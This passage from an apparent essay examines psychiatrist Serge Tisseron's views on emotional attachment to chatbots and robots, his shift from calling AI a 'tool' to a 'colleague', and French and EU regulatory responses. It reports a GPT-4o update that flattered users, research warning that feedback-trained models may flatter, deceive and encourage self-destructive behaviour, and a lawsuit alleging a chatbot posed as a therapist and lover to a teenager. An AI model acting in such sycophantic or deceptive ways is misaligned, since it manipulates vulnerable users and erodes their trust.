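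A mother in Florida sued Character.ai after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense relationship with one of its chatbots, took his own life in February 2024. According to Kuhn, her complaint accuses the company of programming its systems to pass for a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. Proving or disproving that the company designed them to do this deliberately would require its internal records.

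Flattery, at least, can arise without such a plan. In early 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it called users geniuses and praised supposed perpetual-motion machines. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Kuhn also cites researchers at UC Berkeley who warned that models optimised for positive feedback may learn to flatter people, deceive them and encourage self-destructive behaviour. A company that trains a model on user approval can therefore make it flatter users without intending to. Tisseron's description of designers who want to keep us "hooked" suggests more intention than this requires, though a company that notices the effect and keeps it is hardly blameless.

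Personalisation makes the bond more valuable to a seller. Kuhn describes an experiment from the Swiss university EPFL in which AI systems given biographical information about people were nearly twice as effective as humans at changing their minds. A companion app that stores years of confidences would have far more information than that. The experiment tested arguments rather than sales, but it shows why Tisseron connects attachment with influence.

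There is less evidence that companies design their products to make users lonelier. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, a classifier found reminders of the value of human connection in about 23 per cent of ChatGPT's typed messages, and suggestions for social activities in about 15 per cent. A company trying to isolate its customers would be unlikely to leave those in, although it can still profit from people who are already lonely.

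The contrast with social media is also less sharp than the two names suggest. Kuhn calls user retention a key measure of success for chatbot companies, and social networks want to keep people online too. But a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee brings in the same revenue whether they talk for five minutes or five hours, and every reply adds to the company's computing costs. Such a company has more to gain from customers being too attached to cancel than from their talking longer. In that respect Tisseron is right that the business is different. His claim that it is also more dangerous remains a judgement, since the trial and the surveys did not compare chatbots with social media.

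If a social network closes, people who met on it can still find one another elsewhere. But when the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, a user called Mike lost Anne, the chatbot he had created on it. "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," he said in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* He hoped she could come back, but that depended on the company.

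## From tool to colleague: what he asks of users, schools and lawmakers

Tisseron's advice on how people should treat machines has changed more clearly than anything else he says. On 9 October 2018, he wrote in the Swiss newspaper Le Temps that wherever there is a relationship, a robot must be "a tool like any other". According to Fourcaud, he told the Ludoviales conference on 18 March 2026 that we must learn to treat AI "as colleagues rather than tools".

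### Is this a reversal?

In 2018 Tisseron wrote that robots should replace people only in tasks that involve no dealings with other people, especially dangerous, dirty or repetitive ones. In other work, a robot should help professionals do better what they already did without it. A nurse might use one with a patient, for example, but the patient would remain in her care.

Tisseron also wanted the word "tool" to keep users at a distance from machines that would soon simulate emotions and even humour. He feared that people would come to prefer such robots because they are more predictable than humans.

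According to Fourcaud, Tisseron's reason in 2026 for treating AI as a colleague rather than a tool was that it contains biases and errors and has its own internal logic, so it is not reliable or predictable in the way a tool is. Most people would read through a colleague's draft before sending it out, though few check a calculator's sums.

He also argued against seeing AI as a superior, a view he traced to two founders of the field. John McCarthy imagined a "universal problem solver", and Alan Turing proposed to call a machine intelligent if it could pass for a human. Tisseron said that together their ideas lead us to see AI as "the equivalent of an extraordinary human being". It often gives us the impression "that we are idiots", and some people in education treat it as an authority, so calling it a "colleague" lowers its status for them.

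Tisseron's 2018 advice therefore addressed the danger of crediting machines with feelings, while his 2026 advice addressed the danger of crediting them with competence. He can consistently say that a chatbot feels nothing and that its answers need checking. In the 2026 talk he still attacked designers' deceptive anthropomorphism.

His view of how machines behave did change. The robots he worried about in 2018 were predictable, whereas a generative chatbot can be wrong in ways nobody expects. Its manner is still predictable, since it is nearly always patient and agreeable, so his old fear can still apply alongside the new one.

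"Colleague" also has a precedent in his earlier work. In a 2001 article on video games, he wrote that people would have to treat computers and robots "alternately" as equivalents of human beings and as inert mechanisms. They would even have to credit the machines with human reasoning and emotions while using them. The quotation comes from a hostile tract, Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Serge Tisseron, commis voyageur de l'industrie numérique*, which makes cuts to the passage. If the quotation is fair, he has believed for 25 years that people need two attitudes toward these machines, and "tool" and "colleague" each express one of them.

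### The case against "colleague"

The linguist Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, who studies how people interact with computers, want to drop such words altogether. Guillaud (2026) summarises their case in *Désanthropomorphiser l'IA*. They argue that human terms make a machine's abilities seem comparable to ours, and that we should instead describe systems by their functions and attribute actions to the people who use them. They would replace "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", "hallucination" with "undesirable result" and "chatbot" with "conversation simulator".

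By this standard, "colleague" is a bad choice of word. A colleague has judgement and can answer for their mistakes. If a chatbot gives a pupil a false date, only people at the company or in the classroom can answer for it. Tisseron made a similar point in 2018, when the first risk on his list was that a machine's apparent autonomy would make us forget the programmer behind it. Calling the machine a colleague adds to that risk.

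The word may also increase the trust it is meant to reduce. Guillaud cites research which found that users give more credit to information from a chatbot that presents itself as human. This is indirect evidence against Tisseron's choice of word, since the research concerns how the chatbot presents itself, not what a teacher calls it.

People can also become attached to machines they work with. *The phenomenon of attachment to 'social' robots* (2024), an opinion by COMETS, the CNRS ethics committee, lists "a favourite colleague" alongside friend, pet and spouse among the roles a machine can take on for its user. It adds that workers have sometimes adopted a locomotive or a loom into their team and given it a woman's name. Tisseron's own example of soldiers and their bomb-disposal robots also shows attachment to a colleague.

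In a July 2018 interview with Le Monde, which COMETS quotes, Tisseron distinguished anthropomorphism from animism. In anthropomorphism, people project their feelings onto an object but are "aware that this is a projection". In animism, they believe the object has the same abilities as they do. He spoke of the "happiness" of anthropomorphism and the "illusions" of animism. On this view, people can treat a chatbot as a colleague without harm as long as they know they are pretending.

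If his 2015 argument is right, a new vocabulary would achieve little. People who are going to treat a chatbot as some kind of person are safer thinking of it as a fallible colleague than as a mother. Bender and Inie's terms are also hard to adopt, as Guillaud admits while praising the attempt, and few people will say "Anthropic's conversation simulator" when they mean Claude.

Other critics would rather change the machines. The philosopher Anne Alombert wants companies to stop their chatbots from passing for people, and Guillaud suggests that chatbots could stop saying "I". Ben Shneiderman, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, would build them as tools for particular tasks. He points out that a map application gives directions without asking why the user is making the trip. He says human-like chatbots create a "cognitive dissonance" about what users are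 dealing with and how far to trust it. Tisseron used the same term in 2018, when he too wanted machines to be tools.

Amanda Askell, who is responsible for Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, disagrees with Shneiderman. She says that tools have no judgement and that a wrench never tells anyone not to build something. She wants Claude to be human enough to explain its limits and justify a refusal. She and Tisseron both reject the word "tool", but for nearly opposite reasons, since she wants the machine to exercise judgement and he wants users to doubt it. But a program can decline a dangerous request without having a charming personality. Guillaud notes that a document used in training Claude compares it to a brilliant friend with the knowledge of a doctor and a lawyer, which is much closer to what Tisseron fears than a colleague is.

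Calling AI a "colleague" works reasonably well as a way to tell people to check what it produces, but it describes AI poorly. A teacher could get the same result by telling pupils to read AI's answers as they would a stranger's.

### His remedies, early and late

In an early, undated interview with Université Paris Cité, Tisseron called for laws to protect personal data and to ban advertisements that present robots as having emotions. He said owners should know how to unplug a robot, and suggested that manufacturers could give it a transparent casing as a reminder that it is a machine. He was also trying to develop a test to identify the people best suited to using robots, because someone who feels too much empathy for a machine finds it harder to give it orders or replace it.

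In his Le Temps column, he also called for help for workers who have to change occupation, and for lessons from primary school onwards in programming, assembling and taking apart robots. According to the listener's account from Lycée François 1er, by January 2022 he had made proposals "at European level" for a code of ethics that would bind manufacturers and the large technology firms.

Several of these ideas suit robots better than chatbots. Software has no casing to make transparent, and anyone can already close ChatGPT in a second, but people who depend on it don't want to. The advertising ban adapts better, since lawmakers could extend it from what companies say about their products to what the products say about themselves, such as when a companion app tells users it missed them.

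The evidence on programming lessons is mixed. COMETS observes that researchers who design social robots appear to be shielded from attachment to them, perhaps because they know how the machines work. But technical knowledge evidently doesn't protect everyone. In the same opinion, COMETS notes that some of the students who helped Weizenbaum with ELIZA tended to think it really understood them, and that Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared the company's LaMDA system sentient in 2022.

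Since ChatGPT's release, Tisseron has put more weight on how people relate to machines. At Ludoviales, he said the educational question was how to train students to deal intelligently with systems that are often wrong. He had already said in another early interview with Université Paris Cité that the world of tomorrow would need psychologists who think about people's relations with machines, but he now presents such thinking as something every pupil needs.

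His other recent proposal is much vaguer. Élucid's editors write that he thinks AI must be reconsidered as a "common good", so that people do not lose their autonomy, critical thinking and freedom. This could mean publicly owned chatbots, models that anyone can inspect and adapt, or simply stricter control of private ones. Public ownership would remove the profit motive behind the economy of attachment, but a lonely person can grow just as fond of a state-run chatbot, and a government might also want to know what its citizens confide in it.

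Tisseron does not appear to have made a specific legal demand about chatbots since 2022. He asks in the title of a recent book whether social media should be banned for young people, but that is a different product. The vagueness is surprising, because he has helped bring about a precise rule before, one that did not depend on defining a common good. IHU Unisinos (2021), the site of a Brazilian Jesuit institute, credits his studies with providing the basis for French restrictions on television for babies and toddlers, including a warning that the authorities made compulsory in 2008.

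### Two French expert bodies

COMETS lists Tisseron among the eleven people it consulted for its opinion. The group also included other psychiatrists, philosophers, anthropologists and two people from robotics companies. The opinion cites him on the soldiers' robots, the difference between anthropomorphism and animism, and the idea that customising a machine strengthens attachment to it. His ideas clearly contributed to the analysis, but the opinion doesn't link him to any particular recommendation.

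Tisseron mostly blames companies, whereas COMETS addresses its recommendations to public researchers, whose work on human-like hesitations and facial expressions can end up in commercial products. It also criticises their vocabulary, as Bender and Inie would. Researchers who write about a robot's "mental and emotional state", it says, in a sense attribute a psychology to the robot.

Tisseron has a weaker connection to the commission on generative AI, of which he was not a member. In February 2026, a French minister asked the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), a public advisory council, to set it up, and President Macron received its report on 10 November. The psychiatrists Raphaël Gaillard and Amine Benyamina chaired it with the computer scientist Serena Villata. Its work covered chatbots, AI companions and toys containing AI, according to the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission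 d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026). CIANum's summary, *Protéger sans empêcher*, describes the hearings by type of witness without giving names, so it doesn't settle whether Tisseron gave evidence.

The table compares what he and the two bodies have proposed.

| Area | Tisseron | COMETS, 2024 | Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like design | Ban on adverts showing robots with emotions; transparent casings | Researchers should weigh the pros and cons of human form and simulated emotion | Strict limits, from the design stage, on excessive flattery and anthropomorphism |
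| Testing | A test of which people are suited to robots | Large, long-term studies of users | Independent evaluation of systems before and after release |
| Education | Programming and dismantling robots; later, dealing critically with AI | Ethics training for researchers and in science courses | AI education for everyone from an early age |
| Data | Protection of users' privacy | An observatory to collect data on use and its effects | Access for authorities and approved researchers to data on training, use and monetisation |

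Others had reached the same concern about human-like design by different routes, so the overlap does not prove influence. Célia Zolynski, a law professor who sat on the commission, and Judith Rochfeld had already called for legal protection against "mental capitalism", the monetisation of data about people's emotions. COMETS also cites that work.

The commission differs from Tisseron mainly on who should be responsible for protecting users. According to the council's summary, protection must not be left to users or those around them. Tisseron's advice to treat AI as a colleague leaves much of that responsibility with users, who have to stay alert through every conversation. The widow with a companion app in the earlier example would struggle to do that at three in the morning. The commission also wants education, but it would first require companies to change their products. Xinhua's *France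 : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) reports that the aim is to stop companies from exploiting users' psychological vulnerabilities for profit.

According to Blick, the commission would also require companies to block dangerous requests on systems that minors can use. Tisseron's age limit for smart speakers depends on parents to enforce it.

The word "excessive" will be hard to apply, because even a chatbot that says "I'm sorry to hear that" is slightly humanlike. A strict reading would rule out some of the warmth that users say helps them, while a loose one would change little. CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*, an interview with Villata, introduces the report as a call to remove "all" emotional bias from these systems, which goes considerably further than limiting the excess.

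### What European law already requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses part of this. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned systems that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, either through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. Under the Act's timetable, from 2 August 2026 providers must also design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

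This disclosure duty will do little to prevent attachment, because people who know they are talking to a machine still tend to form a bond with it, as COMETS also observes. Disclosure does help against fraud, and it protects the few who mistake the machine for a person.

The ban on manipulation comes closer to his concern, but regulators would have to show that a technique distorted someone's decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. That may be possible when a chatbot encourages a teenager towards suicide, but it is much harder when a widow slowly stops phoning her sister, because no single message causes the harm and she may say she is happy with the app.

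The Act also requires companies to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, but its definition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a voice or a face. The rule therefore applies to an app that detects sadness in a trembling voice but not to one that infers it from a typed message, even if both send the same reply.

In a chapter heading of its report, CIANum calls the current legal framework "partial" and ill-suited to the vulnerabilities that generative AI creates. That criticism seems fair when it comes to emotional attachment. France probably cannot fill the gap alone, because the AI Act sets common rules for selling these systems across the EU, and a French requirement to evaluate every chatbot before release could conflict with them.

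### Does good advice help to sell the machines?

Some critics object to advising people on good use at all. On 4 December 2013, Pièces et main d'œuvre, an anti-industrial group in Grenoble, published a tract whose title calls Tisseron a travelling salesman for the digital industry. The tract is about screens and video games, and offers no evidence that the industry paid him. The group argues that by telling parents everything is a matter of dosage and negotiation, he calms their doubts and adapts their children to machines they could refuse. "We do not need coaches in digital parenting," it writes, pointing to Silicon Valley executives who send their own children to a school without screens.

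In a 2022 talk at INSEAD, Tisseron said that whether screens are harmful depends on how people use them, according to the account by Lycée François 1er. He said that books develop a child's ability to tell his own story and screens his ability to react to the unexpected, so schools should find a balance, with books coming first.

This answers the claim that screens are worthless, but the group's main point was that people are free to refuse. Tisseron sometimes recommends refusal, as with smart speakers for young children. For adults, he mostly assumes that the machines will stay, and teaching pupils to work with AI colleagues rests on the same assumption. The commission, which called its report "Protect without preventing", shares it. With 33 million users in France at the start of 2026, advice to refuse would reach few of the people who already confide in a chatbot. It might still persuade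 a parent who has not yet bought a talking toy.
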